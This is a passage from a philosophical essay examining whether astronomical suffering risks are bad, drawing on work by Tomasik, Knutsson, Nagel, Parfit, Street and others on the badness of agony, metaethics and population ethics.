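# Are suffering risks bad? What can be argued directly and what depends on contested moral theory

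## What suffering risks are and what is claimed when they are called bad

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of outcomes that contain suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. Most of the outcomes people have in mind lie in a distant future in which humans, their descendants or their machines have spread through space. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts them by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing another aim, as when a civilisation runs vast simulations whose inhabitants can feel pain. Agential s-risks involve suffering that somebody inflicts on purpose, out of cruelty or revenge or to carry out a threat. Natural s-risks include the hunger and disease that animals on other planets may suffer, as wild animals on Earth do, with nobody there to help. The nearest precedent, though far smaller, is factory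 farming, which by 2020 was killing about 70 billion land animals a year.

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, counted fewer than fifty people working on suffering risks worldwide in its profile *S-risks*. Much of the writing comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and is mostly about how such outcomes might come about and how to prevent them. Calling these outcomes "bad" can mean several different things, some of them hard to establish, even though it can seem obvious that the outcomes would be bad.

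### How the definition changed

The idea grew out of a worry about space colonisation. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik (2011) pointed out that settlers might carry wild animals to other planets, that scientists with enormous computers might simulate the evolution of creatures able to feel pain, and that useful software might contain processes similar enough to pain in animal brains to count as suffering. He estimated a probability of about 70% that colonisation by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it prevents. That estimate doesn't count happiness. He granted in a footnote that colonisation would plausibly bring more happiness as well, and that some people think this makes up for the suffering, so a reader could accept his estimate and still hope for colonisation.

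Tomasik asked whether suffering would increase or decrease, but later writers wanted a threshold. In *S-risks*, a talk for newcomers, Max Daniel (2017) borrowed a scheme from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that ranks risks by scope (how many individuals they affect) and severity (how bad things get for each of them). A fatal car crash is severe but affects few people. Inescapable torture for the rest of one's life is arguably more severe. Daniel placed s-risks at the far end of both scales, defining them as risks of severe suffering of cosmic extent, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". 80,000 Hours still uses a version of this wording, and Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, quotes another from a 2022 book by Tobias Baumann.

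One objection is that a big enough future easily passes a threshold set by Earth's past suffering. Imagine a civilisation spread over many galaxies in which life is wonderful for everybody, except that each year one person in 100 billion gets a headache. With 10³⁵ inhabitants, it would have 10²⁴ headaches a year, which would eventually add up to far more suffering than Earth has seen. The risk of such a future is then an s-risk, just like the risk of a future in which everybody is tortured all the time. Yet even a person who cares only about suffering should almost ignore the first risk if there is any real chance of the second.

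Daniel's definition includes the word "severe", which 80,000 Hours leaves out, and so excludes the headache example. But the same problem arises if each headache is replaced with an hour of agony. The future then contains 10²⁴ such hours a year, while all but one inhabitant in 100 billion are still spared. Whether that future is a near-utopia or an atrocity is a moral dispute that no definition will settle. The headache example also assumes that enough headaches amount to more suffering than all the wars and famines in history. Somebody who denies that small pains add up to great ones would not accept that the headaches pass the threshold at all.

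David Althaus and Lukas Gloor changed the standard of comparison in the current edition of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), last edited in 2019. They require an event to produce a cosmically significant amount of suffering, meaning "significant relative to expected future suffering". Expected suffering is the average of the suffering in each possible future, weighted by that future's probability, and they count only suffering that present actions can influence. If there is one chance in a thousand that 10³⁵ beings will live in misery, the expected number of miserable lives is 10³², and the headaches are negligible by comparison.

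Under the new yardstick, what counts as an s-risk depends on a forecast, so two people with identical values can classify the same event differently. The same article gives the example of an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this an s-risk but not an existential risk, which is a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Measured against 10³² expected miserable lives, though, 10²⁵ is one part in ten million, which hardly sounds significant. A reader who puts the chance of the miserable future at one in ten billion would easily count the same event as an s-risk.

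Neither wording mentions happiness. Knutsson notes that people who write about s-risks generally count mixed outcomes among them, as long as the outcomes contain vast severe suffering. The definitions agree that an s-risk is a risk of an outcome containing suffering on an astronomical scale, which is enough to discuss whether s-risks are bad. They don't specify what else the outcome contains, and much of the disagreement comes from this.

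The philosopher Knutsson takes "risk" and "disaster" to be value-laden terms, because a disaster is something very bad and a risk involves something unwanted. Calling a possible future an s-risk therefore already passes some judgement on it, so the label can't be evidence that the judgement is right. Knutsson writes of "purported" risks and disasters where he doubts the judgement. For instance, he sees no disaster if a lifeless planet stays lifeless, while somebody who thinks of the happy lives it might have supported may see a very great one.

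### Likelihood, and four claims about badness

How likely an outcome is and how bad it would be are separate questions. Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. DiGiovanni mentions some general reasons to think they are very unlikely: there is no direct empirical evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. Whether a universe full of torture would be bad doesn't depend on these arguments, because we can assume that it happens and then ask how bad it is.

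Even then the question is ambiguous. People who call an s-risk bad may be making any of four claims, listed here from the most modest to the most ambitious:

1. The suffering in the outcome is bad.
2. The outcome as a whole is bad, once one counts whatever good it contains.
3. The outcome is worse than extinction, or worse than missing out on some great good.
4. Preventing the outcome should come before other aims.

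Daniel says that suffering is undesirable under every plausible value system, all else being equal. Because of that qualification, a person can agree that the suffering is bad and still call the outcome as a whole wonderful.

Daniel's example is a universe in which one quarter is full of suffering and three quarters are full of happiness. He thinks that on all plausible moral views, preventing the suffering there would be valuable. Calling the whole universe bad also requires a view about how much happiness can make up for a given amount of suffering, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls a normative exchange rate. Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering equally and rank outcomes by total happiness minus total suffering, so they will count this universe as very good if the happiness is as intense as the suffering. Many people with suffering-focused views, which give primary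 or special importance to preventing suffering, would count it as a catastrophe. Daniel spoke for an institute committed to suffering-focused ethics.

Comparing suffering risks with extinction requires further assumptions. In Daniel's scheme, extinction removes everything of value, whereas the worst outcomes also put something terrible in its place. That reasoning applies to a future with nothing good in it, but not to the universe that is three quarters happy, where the good is still present. If someone regards an empty universe as neither good nor bad, any outcome that is bad overall is automatically worse than extinction, so the comparison adds little to the claim that the outcome is bad. It adds a great deal if they regard extinction as a tragedy in its own right, or are comparing the suffering with a flourishing future that never arrives.

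Daniel warned against inferring that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do from the claim that they are the worst risks. He rejected the premise that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks. Working on a risk makes no sense, however terrible it would be, if it has no chance of happening or nobody can reduce it, and it also matters how many others are already working on it. Conversely, a person could prioritize s-risks because so few people work on them, without thinking them worse than extinction.

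People who disagree about whether s-risks are bad often have different claims from this list in mind. In the earlier example of 10²⁵ unhappy beings among 10³⁵ happy ones, an enthusiast for space colonisation may say that the future is not bad, meaning that it is good overall. A critic may answer that 10²⁵ miserable lives are obviously terrible, which the enthusiast never denied. Baumann (2020) keeps such claims apart in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*. He calls it uncontroversial that avoiding suffering is very important, but concedes that some views do not make it the top priority and adds that other goals arguably have just as good a claim to be uncontroversially important.

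### The premises behind giving s-risks priority

The most elaborate argument is for the claim that preventing suffering risks should come first. DiGiovanni, drawing partly on Baumann, argues from three premises: people ought to focus on influencing the long-term future; within that focus, reducing expected intense suffering ought to be among the top priorities; and the most effective way to reduce it is to try to avoid the worst plausible outcomes. Each premise combines value judgments with factual claims, in different proportions.

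The focus on the long-term future is called longtermism. DiGiovanni divides it into a normative part, that what people do now could affect a large majority of the beings who matter morally, and an empirical part, that people can predict enough to do those beings some good. The normative part combines a value judgement, that future beings matter as much as present ones, with a forecast that they will vastly outnumber present ones. Baumann lists the two separately. The main objection to the empirical part, known as cluelessness, is that the far future may depend on so many unpredictable factors that nobody can tell which actions help. DiGiovanni replies that some states of the world last for a very long time once entered, so it may be enough to foresee which of these states a near-term choice makes more likely. He admits that it may still be very hard to tell which of them are more prone to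 s-risks.

The premise about suffering is both normative and empirical. The normative part concerns how much weight preventing suffering deserves against other goals, such as creating happy lives. The empirical part concerns how much suffering a given effort can prevent, compared with the good it could do elsewhere. Either part can be the main reason for prioritizing s-risks. A classical utilitarian who expects the future to go very badly may put s-risks first, and so may a person with strongly suffering-focused values who expects it to go rather well. On a lexical threshold view, some suffering is so severe that no amount of good can outweigh it. Baumann points out that whether to give such suffering priority is then an entirely normative question, since there is no trade-off to calculate.

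DiGiovanni also describes a way to reach the same priority without giving suffering general precedence. It relies on the Asymmetry, the claim that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy life is at best neutral. Someone can accept this claim and still think that making existing people happier is as urgent as relieving their pain. But for people who do not yet exist, the Asymmetry favours preventing miserable lives over creating happy ones.

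The premise about worst cases rests mainly on a model of how the future might go. Baumann considers three possible futures: one without severe suffering, one with about as much suffering as there is now, and one in which an s-risk comes about. If these futures contained, for illustration, 0, 1 and 1,000 units of suffering, moving one percentage point of probability from the worst to the middle one would lower expected suffering by 9.99 units, while moving one percentage point from the middle to the best one would lower it by 0.01. The first change reduces expected suffering about a thousand times as much, so targeting the worst case would still be more effective if it were a hundred times harder to influence. DiGiovanni adds the condition that a fairly small set of factors, over which people now have some influence, accounts for much of the expected suffering.

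All of that is empirical, but the arithmetic also depends on a normative rule that people should act on expected values even when the probabilities are very small. Baumann is uneasy about this rule and worries about "Pascalian" reasoning, in which a tiny chance of an enormous stake overrides everything else. He supports a moderate rather than exclusive focus on worst cases.

The claim that s-risks are bad belongs to the normative part of this argument's premise about suffering. Someone can reject longtermism because the far future is too hard to predict without taking a position on whether an astronomical amount of suffering would be bad.

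### Arguments about cases, theories and metaethics

An object-level argument for a moral verdict appeals to features of a particular outcome, such as what the victims feel or whether anybody could escape. Knutsson argues this way. He considers things like who bears a risk and whether they consented to it, and declines to apply a general ethical theory such as utilitarianism.

A normative theory is a general account of what is good, bad, right or wrong, and why. People who hold one judge cases by applying it. A classical utilitarian, for example, adds up the happiness and subtracts the suffering, whether the case involves a village or a galaxy. An axiology is a partial theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse without specifying how anyone should act.

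Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether they can be true and how anyone could know them. Tomasik's example shows how little a metaethical position may settle. He doubts that there is any moral truth because, he argues, the simplest account of the world does without one. Even if there were a moral truth, he adds, a superintelligent machine might not care about it, much as many brilliant people know what farm animals go through and eat meat anyway. Yet he is firmly committed to reducing suffering. A philosopher who believes in moral facts could share all his priorities and disagree with him only about what they are both doing when they call suffering bad. Metaethics could make a difference when a dispute outlasts all the arguments, because at least one side is mistaken if there are moral facts, whereas perhaps neither is if there are none.

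Object-level arguments are less separate from theory than these definitions suggest. For example, the claim that ten people in agony are worse than one relies on the general premise that harms to separate people add up. A sensible test for an object-level argument is therefore to identify the general premises it needs and see how many rival theories are compatible with them. If almost every theory is, the argument is well supported even while the theories remain in dispute.

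The seven imagined cases below test such premises. Each case's outcome or probabilities are stipulated, so none depends on a forecast. Some of the premises concern whether suffering is bad for its own sake and whether some of it is too severe for anything to make up for. Others concern aggregation, the combining of the good and bad in many lives into one judgement about a whole outcome. The sum of headaches needed a premise of this kind. The rest concern sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Tomasik's simulated creatures add to the suffering in the universe only if they can feel something, and philosophers disagree about whether a digital mind could.

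## One person in agony: can suffering be shown to be bad?

Suppose one person is in agony. She has done nothing to deserve it, and she desperately wants it to stop. The agony doesn't warn her of an injury, teach her anything or make anyone safer.

Nearly everyone will judge her agony bad, and most people would find it odd to ask whether it is. The question matters because an astronomical amount of suffering consists of episodes like hers. Someone who saw nothing bad in her agony would have no obvious reason to object to 10³² miserable lives, whatever the right view about how numbers matter.

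The agony in this case serves no purpose, so the usual reasons for saying that pain can be good don't apply. Pain makes a child pull her hand off a hot stove. Grief is painful too, yet many mourners would not want to be without it. Andrew Hookom, in *But What Kind of Badness*, uses grief to argue that a claim may be true of pain as such without being true of each particular pain.

"Bad" can still mean two things. The agony may be bad for her, which gives her a reason to want it to end, or it may be bad no matter who has it, which gives everybody such a reason. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it belongs only to a particular person, and agent-neutral if it is a reason for anyone. Most of the difficulty lies in showing that her agent-relative reason supports an agent-neutral one.

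### Feeling bad and being bad

The obvious evidence that her agony is bad is how it feels to her. Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, built a whole moral theory on this evidence. She now publishes as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, and her book *The feeling of value* (2016) starts from the same idea, that people experience value directly. Her argument about pain goes roughly like this:

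1. Agony, fear, despair and other unpleasant experiences share a felt quality.
2. People can tell, by attending to their own experience, whether it has this quality.
3. The quality is what badness is.
4. So a person in agony can know that her experience is bad.

Hewitt thinks that people get the concept of badness from this feeling, much as they get the concept of red from seeing red things. In her view, the feeling itself is the bad thing. It is not a sign of badness in something else, as indignation might seem to be a sign that an act is wrong.

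Neil Sinhababu's *The epistemic argument for hedonism* reaches a similar conclusion by starting from moral scepticism. Sinhababu argues that people disagree about morality so widely that a great many moral beliefs must be false. At the end of the *Odyssey*, for example, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu concludes that people should keep only the moral beliefs that come from a reliable process, and he thinks the only such process is introspection about what an experience is like. Someone who looks at a lemon can tell that her experience of yellow is bright, and he thinks people can tell in the same way that pleasure is good and that unpleasant experiences are bad. Even Eric Schwitzgebel, a leading sceptic about introspection, concedes that people can tell when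 they are in serious pain.

Sinhababu's conclusion is much stronger than this case requires. He wants to give up every moral belief that does not follow from the value of pleasure and pain. Someone can agree that experiencing agony shows that it is bad and still believe that people have rights and should keep their promises. If his method works, it works equally well for pleasure and pain, so it gives no special priority to suffering. Whether happiness is a true counterpart to suffering matters once an outcome contains both.

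The step most open to attack is identifying the felt quality of agony with badness. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing is really good or bad, can agree that agony feels bad but deny that anybody ought to prevent it. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Joe Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that pleasure and pain have distinctive feels and that people have specially direct access to them. He still thinks the argument fails, whichever view one takes of what badness is. If badness is something over and above the natural world, access to a feeling is not access to badness. If badness is identical with some natural property, somebody still has to work out which one by studying how the concept of badness picks out its object, not by examining the pain more closely.

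Hewitt answers that there is no gap, because "bad" in its most basic sense just means having this quality. The philosopher G. E. Moore famously objected to definitions like this. If the two meant the same thing, it should make no sense to ask whether an experience with the quality is really bad, yet the question seems to make sense. Hewitt replies that people who find the question open are partly asking whether a pain is bad all things considered, which depends on its effects.

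Our case is a fair test of this reply, since the agony has no good effects. If Hewitt is right, the question should seem much less open here than it does for a visit to the dentist. It probably does seem less open to most people, which favours her a little. But the question would also seem closed if humans simply could not help hating agony, and a nihilist will prefer that explanation. Sinhababu avoids the claim about meaning by saying that goodness is pleasure in the way that water is H₂O, which chemists discovered by experiment. He then needs an account of how moral concepts come to refer to pleasure and pain. He sketches one but says that defending it would take too long.

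A more modest conclusion is easier to defend. In *Hedonic Value* (1998), Stuart Rachels argues that someone in severe pain has evidence that the experience is bad in some way. This evidence may fall short of proof, but it is about as good as anyone has for a moral claim.

### Pain that does not bother the person who has it

Pain asymbolia is a rare condition that usually follows damage to the insula, a part of the brain. People with it can recognise and locate a pain but do not mind it, and some smile when a doctor pricks them. Hewitt discusses related cases. Patients who take morphine or oxycodone often report that the pain is still there but they no longer care about it, and surgeons and neurologists have seen the same effect after lobotomies and after damage to the anterior cingulate cortex.

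If pain can be present without bothering anybody, perhaps pain is not bad in itself. Hewitt quotes the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who points out that lying down or taking a tranquilliser helps even though the sensations stay the same. Korsgaard concludes that the painfulness of pain lies in people's inclination to fight the sensations. Hewitt accepts the medical evidence and divides ordinary pain into the sensation of a burn or a stab, with its location and its sharp or dull character, and the unpleasantness. On her account, only the unpleasantness is bad, and a patient on morphine no longer feels it but still has the sensation.

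The claim to defend is that suffering is bad, which is slightly different from the claim that pain is bad. The woman in our case wants her agony to stop, so the contented patient is not a counterexample to the judgement that her suffering is bad. The distinction will matter again for beings that might register damage without minding it, such as some digital workers.

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of fact the badness of suffering is. Sharon Street's 2006 paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* argues against the realist view that pain is bad regardless of anyone's attitude toward it. If a sensation can be a pain even when the person who has it likes it, the realist must call it bad even for her, which is hard to believe. If a sensation counts as pain only when the person who has it reacts against it, its badness depends on her attitude, and Street thinks this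 concedes the point to anti-realism.

Hewitt replies that the reaction is itself something felt, and that its badness does not depend on any further judgement about it. The philosopher Austen Clark disagrees, holding that the awfulness of pain is only a disposition to avoid it and has no feel of its own. The woman's predicament hardly depends on which of them is right. If she came to believe that agony is harmless, she would be just as badly off. Her suffering does not depend on her opinions about it, even if it depends on her aversion, so a realist can claim the first point and concede the second to Street. *Pain's Evils* argues that pain is intrinsically bad partly because it is both unpleasant and disliked, as her agony is.

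### From her pain to everybody's

Thomas Nagel made the best-known case for the wider claim in his 1979 Oxford lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*. He imagines a man in hospital with severe burns, next to another burned man who is groaning. The first man understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his neighbour has a reason to take one too. But he cannot see why his neighbour's pain should give him any reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel calls the question crazy because it has an obvious answer, which is that the neighbour's pain is just as awful as his own.

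Written out, the reasoning has three premises:

1. Each man has a reason to want his own pain to stop.
2. What gives him this reason is the awfulness of the pain, and its being his is no part of it.
3. The pain next door is just as awful.

So each man also has a reason to want the other's pain to stop. Nagel finds the alternative peculiar, because someone who thinks pain is bad only for its owner must believe that he has a reason to take an aspirin for his headache, but that there is no reason for him to have the aspirin.

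An egoist, who thinks that people have basic reasons to care only about their own good, will reject the second premise. Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, supports the premise by describing what being in pain is like. Somebody with a burn thinks that the pain has to stop, and on Nagel's account the thought that the pain is their own plays no part in their perception that it is bad.

The observation seems correct, but it proves less than Nagel needs. A reason can depend on a fact that is not part of the experience that prompts it. A father who hears his daughter crying may think only that she needs her lunch, but his special duty to feed her still depends on her being his daughter. George Carlson (1990) makes a similar objection to Nagel in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*. He argues that everybody's pain being equally awful does not show that it is bad for everybody,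 unless there is reason to think the awfulness is agent-neutral, and he finds none in Nagel.

The introspective argument has the same weakness. Sinhababu reasons, correctly, that if other people have exactly the experience he is having, theirs must be good or bad just as his is. But if introspection shows only that his agony is bad for him, it follows only that theirs is bad for them. Hewitt notes that the way pain feels includes no reference to any particular person who should act on it. This does not favour either side, because a feeling that doesn't indicate who should act cannot show that everyone should. She concedes that introspection will not settle the matter, since people may report whatever their theories lead them to expect.

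Her other argument is harder for the egoist to answer. An egoist thinks that the pain he will have in thirty years gives him a reason now, whereas a stranger's pain does not. This requires a deep difference between his future self and a stranger. Derek Parfit argued that there is no such deep fact, and that being the same person over time consists in more particular relations, such as memories and continuing intentions, some of which come in degrees. If Parfit is right, it is strange for reasons to stop at the boundary between one person and another. The egoist can still revise his view without contradicting himself, for instance by caring less about his future selves as the links to them weaken. He would then have rather little reason to save for his old age, which most egoists would find unwelcome.

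In *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, Rachels (2002) tested several such arguments and judged that all but one "fail utterly". The remaining argument is that, on introspection, a person in pain seems to have a reason to end it that doesn't depend on the pain being his. Rachels thinks this gives some grounds for rejecting egoism.

Nagel never claimed to prove that agony is bad. He says that the badness of burn pains does not follow logically from the fact that everyone who has them wants to be rid of them. He argues instead that the burden of proof is on the doubter, because once people ask whether anything matters apart from their own point of view, the badness of agony is the natural first answer. The doubter might describe some grand cosmic order in which agony plays a good part, or show that agent-neutral values are impossible. Nagel thinks nobody has done either.

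Most people who argue about s-risks already accept this burden, because they think there is some reason to pull a drowning stranger out of a river. So they cannot dismiss the woman's agony merely because it is someone else's. An egoist rejects the burden and can do so consistently, but he must then say that a victim's suffering is in itself no reason not to torture her.

One can also argue for the wider claim without treating badness as a property of the pain. *The Reasons We Can Share* (Korsgaard, 1993) reconstructs an earlier argument of Nagel's that starts from resentment. If a stranger torments me, I resent it, and in resenting it I assume that he has a reason to stop, which is that I mind. But to him I am just some person, so I am treating the fact that a person minds as a reason for others. I must then treat it the same way when that person is someone else. This argument does not persuade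 anyone who feels no resentment, but such people are rare.

Korsgaard distinguishes the view that suffering is bad in itself from the view that it is bad for everybody because it is bad for the sufferer. On the second view, values arise between people who can share reasons, and would not exist in a world without such beings. On both views, the agony of a woman whom others could help is bad. The views may differ about a planet of suffering animals with no rational agents anywhere, where defenders of the second view have to explain how anything could be bad at all. They might appeal to the people who now consider that planet from outside.

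### Suffering that somebody deserves

Retributivists think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and some also think it is good in itself when the guilty suffer. If that is right, it is false that agony ought to end no matter who feels it, because whether it should end depends on what the person has done.

A retributivist can fully agree that the suffering of the woman in our case is bad, since she is innocent. Retributivism even seems to presuppose that suffering is bad for the person who suffers. Flogging a man with pain asymbolia would not satisfy anyone who wanted him to suffer for his crimes. Retributivists dispute the step from "bad for him" to "bad". Some make a smaller exception and say that the suffering is still bad, but that its justice makes up for this.

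Hewitt cannot allow either kind of exception, because suffering feels the same to the guilty and the innocent. Sinhababu would discard beliefs about what people deserve, along with other moral beliefs that come from unreliable processes, and he lists vengeance among the matters on which societies have disagreed. A retributivist who trusts strong moral convictions is unlikely to be persuaded.

The exception covers little of what people fear from s-risks. Wild animals on other planets and newly created simulated creatures have committed no crimes. The exception matters most for suffering inflicted as punishment. Even there, most retributivists believe that punishment should be proportionate to the crime, and it is difficult to think of a crime that would warrant a million years of torture. Believers in eternal damnation think that some people deserve worse, and none of the arguments above refutes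 them without relying on a premise they would reject.

### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Parfit approached the subject from the theory of reasons. His target was subjectivism, the view that what a person has reason to do depends entirely on her desires. T. R. Edward sets out the core of his argument from *On What Matters*. Imagine somebody who does not care about his own future agony:

1. This person has a reason to avoid future agony.
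2. Subjectivism implies that he has no such reason.
3. So subjectivism is false.

His most famous example is a man with what he called Future Tuesday Indifference, who cares equally about his whole future except for what will happen to him on future Tuesdays (Parfit, 1995). Given a choice between mild pain on Monday or Wednesday and great agony on Tuesday, he chooses the agony. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and does not expect the agony to hurt any less. If he is nevertheless making a mistake, then being rational involves more than finding ways to get what one wants.

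Subjectivists have a fairly good answer, because the man will want the agony to stop once Tuesday arrives, and they can count that future desire as giving him a reason today. Eden Lin (2017), in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, therefore describes Parfit's argument as a threat to versions of subjectivism that ground present reasons in present desires. David Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, argues that Parfit and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who explain reasons of mere taste by appeal to pleasure and pain, offer no plausible alternative to explaining them by desires.

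Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* argues that if the eccentric's values really were fully coherent, he would have no reason to care about the agony to come. Assessing this claim requires imagining him in detail, and Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses how to do so. If the man's preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets the operation he has scheduled, then, as Street observed, his earlier and later stages are in conflict, with Monday's man plotting to make Tuesday's man suffer. In that case he does not seem coherent. If he instead remains indifferent during Tuesday itself, he resembles a patient with asymbolia, and it becomes doubtful that he is in agony at all.

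Chappell thinks a third interpretation is needed. One candidate is a man who suffers on Tuesday as anyone would, but who still endorses the plan that caused his suffering while he is suffering. Parfit would say he is mistaken, and Street would say he is merely strange. Neither can prove their view to the other, and neither would persuade the man.

Unlike this man, the woman in our case minds her agony now, so subjectivists and their opponents agree that she has a reason to want it to end. Parfit's argument matters more for the claim that others have a reason too, but it gives that claim limited support. He complained that when people postpone an ordeal and so make it worse, the delay does not make the pain less painful "or any less ours". This complaint does not extend to a stranger's agony, which is as painful as mine but is not mine. *Does Anything Matter*, an article about his work, reports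 that Parfit also thought people can have reasons, though not always conclusive ones, to prevent the agony of others. He counted this among the self-evident truths on which he based his defence of objectivity in ethics. A reader who finds it self-evident needs no further argument, but an egoist will say that he does not find it self-evident.

### Would people believe it anyway?

Street's most influential argument is about where such convictions come from. Animals that did not mind burns or broken legs left fewer descendants, so natural selection would have produced creatures convinced that pain is bad whether or not that is independently true. She gives the realist two options. If evolution had nothing to do with the independent truths about value, human convictions would match them only by an extraordinary coincidence. If the realist says instead that human ancestors were selected for their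 ability to grasp those truths, that is a scientific claim, and a poor one, because it is simpler to suppose that creatures survived by avoiding injury.

Sinhababu answers that natural selection favoured accurate introspection in general, since an animal that could not tell what it was experiencing would not have survived long. The belief that pain is bad is then a by-product of a reliable faculty. This is a good answer if introspection reveals that pain is bad, but if it reveals only an unpleasant feeling, its reliability does not show that the feeling is bad. The answer therefore cannot defend the introspective argument against Carlsmith's objection.

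Street also argued that another community's evaluative words could have picked out different properties from ours, and that no standard independent of everybody's attitudes would determine whose sense of "good" was right. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) sides with Timothy Williamson, who asks why both communities could not be stating mind-independent truths about different things. On that view, "her agony is bad" may still be true as English speakers use the word "bad", but the view gives them little to say to a community that uses a different word and ignores her.

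Concern for strangers is harder to explain by natural selection than aversion to one's own burns, because helping strangers can harm the helper. An egoist therefore cannot simply dismiss it as a survival adaptation. But sympathy may have evolved to benefit children and allies and later extended to strangers through habit and argument. If so, its history neither supports nor undermines the beliefs it produces.

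### What the anti-realist can still say

Street allows that pain "may well be bad", as Hewitt quotes her, provided one adds that its badness depends on how creatures respond to it. Much of the dispute is therefore about what people are doing when they judge that agony is bad, a judgement they share.

A moral realist, in Hewitt's terms, thinks that some normative fact makes the judgement that the agony is bad true, independently of anyone's normative judgements. An anti-realist denies this. Constructivists such as Street are anti-realists who think a moral judgement is true if it would survive the right sort of reflection, starting from attitudes a person already has. Expressivists think that somebody who calls the agony bad is expressing an attitude against it or, in Allan Gibbard's version, a plan about what to do. J. L. Mackie thought that objective values do not exist and that people wrongly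 assume they do in ordinary moral talk.

All of these people can want the woman's agony to end and try to end it, and most of them can also call it bad. Expressivists can say that the agony would be bad even if everybody approved of it, because they may disapprove of agony in that imagined world as much as in this one. The philosopher R. M. Hare concluded that so-called subjectivists and objectivists were "saying the same thing in different words". Mackie's followers have to be more careful, since they think that one common meaning of "bad" applies to nothing, but they too can hate what is happening to the woman.

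An anti-realist can still argue with someone who does not care about the woman's agony because she lives far away or will be born in three hundred years. The anti-realist can ask whether he would accept that excuse from a person who could have helped him, and can point out that distance does not dull pain. If he says that she probably does not feel much, the dispute is about a fact. Sinhababu notes that people who feel justified in eating meat easily come to believe that animals do not suffer greatly. Evidence can be used to test such a belief, whatever one thinks about moral truth. Realists also argue by appealing to consistency, imagination and evidence.

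The anti-realist gives up the claim that every rational agent must agree that agony is bad. If someone knows exactly how the agony feels, makes no exceptions in his own favour, resents nothing that others do to him and still does not care, a realist can say that he has missed a truth. Street has to say that, if his attitudes are coherent, he may have no reason to care, though she can oppose him as fiercely as the realist does. Calling him mistaken is unlikely to change his mind, but whether he is mistaken matters to someone who wants to know if her own horror at agony reflects a truth independent of her attitudes.

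Nagel worried about people who go further and conclude, from a sufficiently detached point of view, that nothing matters. He replied that the detached view has to take account of how things appear to individuals, including the woman on the hospital bed. An anti-realist can give a similar reply. If we discovered that value does not exist apart from anyone's attitudes, the woman's attitude to her agony would not change, and a bystander who cared about her would have no less to care about.

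Hewitt thinks realism has one practical advantage. A person who believes that an independent standard determines whether her moral judgements are right is under pressure to correct for her self-interest, and Hewitt argues that anti-realism does not create the same pressure. This is partly a claim about psychology. An anti-realist who values impartiality could put the pressure on herself, though she might not keep it up when relieving a stranger's agony required a large sacrifice.

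## Worlds that contain only suffering: do numbers make them worse?

Knutsson asks readers to imagine a whole world like the hospital room of the woman in agony, filled with "horrible, relentless, sickening torment, cruelty, and slaughter". All the victims are innocent and beg to be killed, and the world contains far more horror than there has ever been on Earth.

Suppose that 10³² people live in this world, each with a welfare of −100, where zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Any torturers are as miserable as everybody else.

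If the same people all had pleasant lives instead, every one of them would be far better off than in the torment world. Anyone who denies that the torment world is worse must say that a world can become unbearable for everyone in it without getting worse. Very few moral theories allow this.

### What moral theories imply about a torment world

Total utilitarians measure the value of a world by adding up everybody's welfare, which gives −10³⁴ here. Averagists divide that total by the number of people and get −100. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) defines two more views, both of which involve adjusting each person's welfare before adding. Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount, so that a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above that amount. With a critical level of 10, each tormented life counts as −110. Prioritarians give more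 weight to a unit of welfare the worse off a person is, so they might score each of these lives at −300. The world is dreadful on all four views because every life in it is dreadful.

A critical-level view with the level set at −200 would count the torment world as good, because every life in it, at −100, is above that level. Defenders of these views usually set the level above zero, and it is hard to imagine why anyone would choose −200. An egalitarian who cared only about equality would also find nothing wrong with the torment world, since its inhabitants are all equally badly off. Cases like this are a good reason for egalitarians to care about how well off people are too, as they normally do.

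Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. The torment world meets this condition because it is bad for everybody in it. A stricter principle, that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, causes more trouble. Many philosophers deny that a person can be worse off than if she had never existed, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody to be better off. If they are right, the torment world is worse for no one than an empty universe, and the stricter principle implies that it is not worse.

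In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit suggests a way around this. He imagines a child so ill that he will live only a few years, in pain that doctors cannot fully relieve. We can say that existing is bad for this child without saying that never existing would have been better for him. An outcome then counts as worse if it is either worse for the people in it or simply bad for them. Parfit still rejected the stricter principle in an essay he left unfinished when he died in 2017.

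His repair lets us call one terrible world bad, but it fails when we compare two with different inhabitants. Suppose that either Jack will have a life much worse than nothing and Jill will never exist, or the other way round. Jack's life would be bad for Jack and Jill's would be bad for Jill, so by this test each outcome is worse than the other. Two torment worlds with different inhabitants produce the same contradiction, so we can't use the test to decide which is worse.

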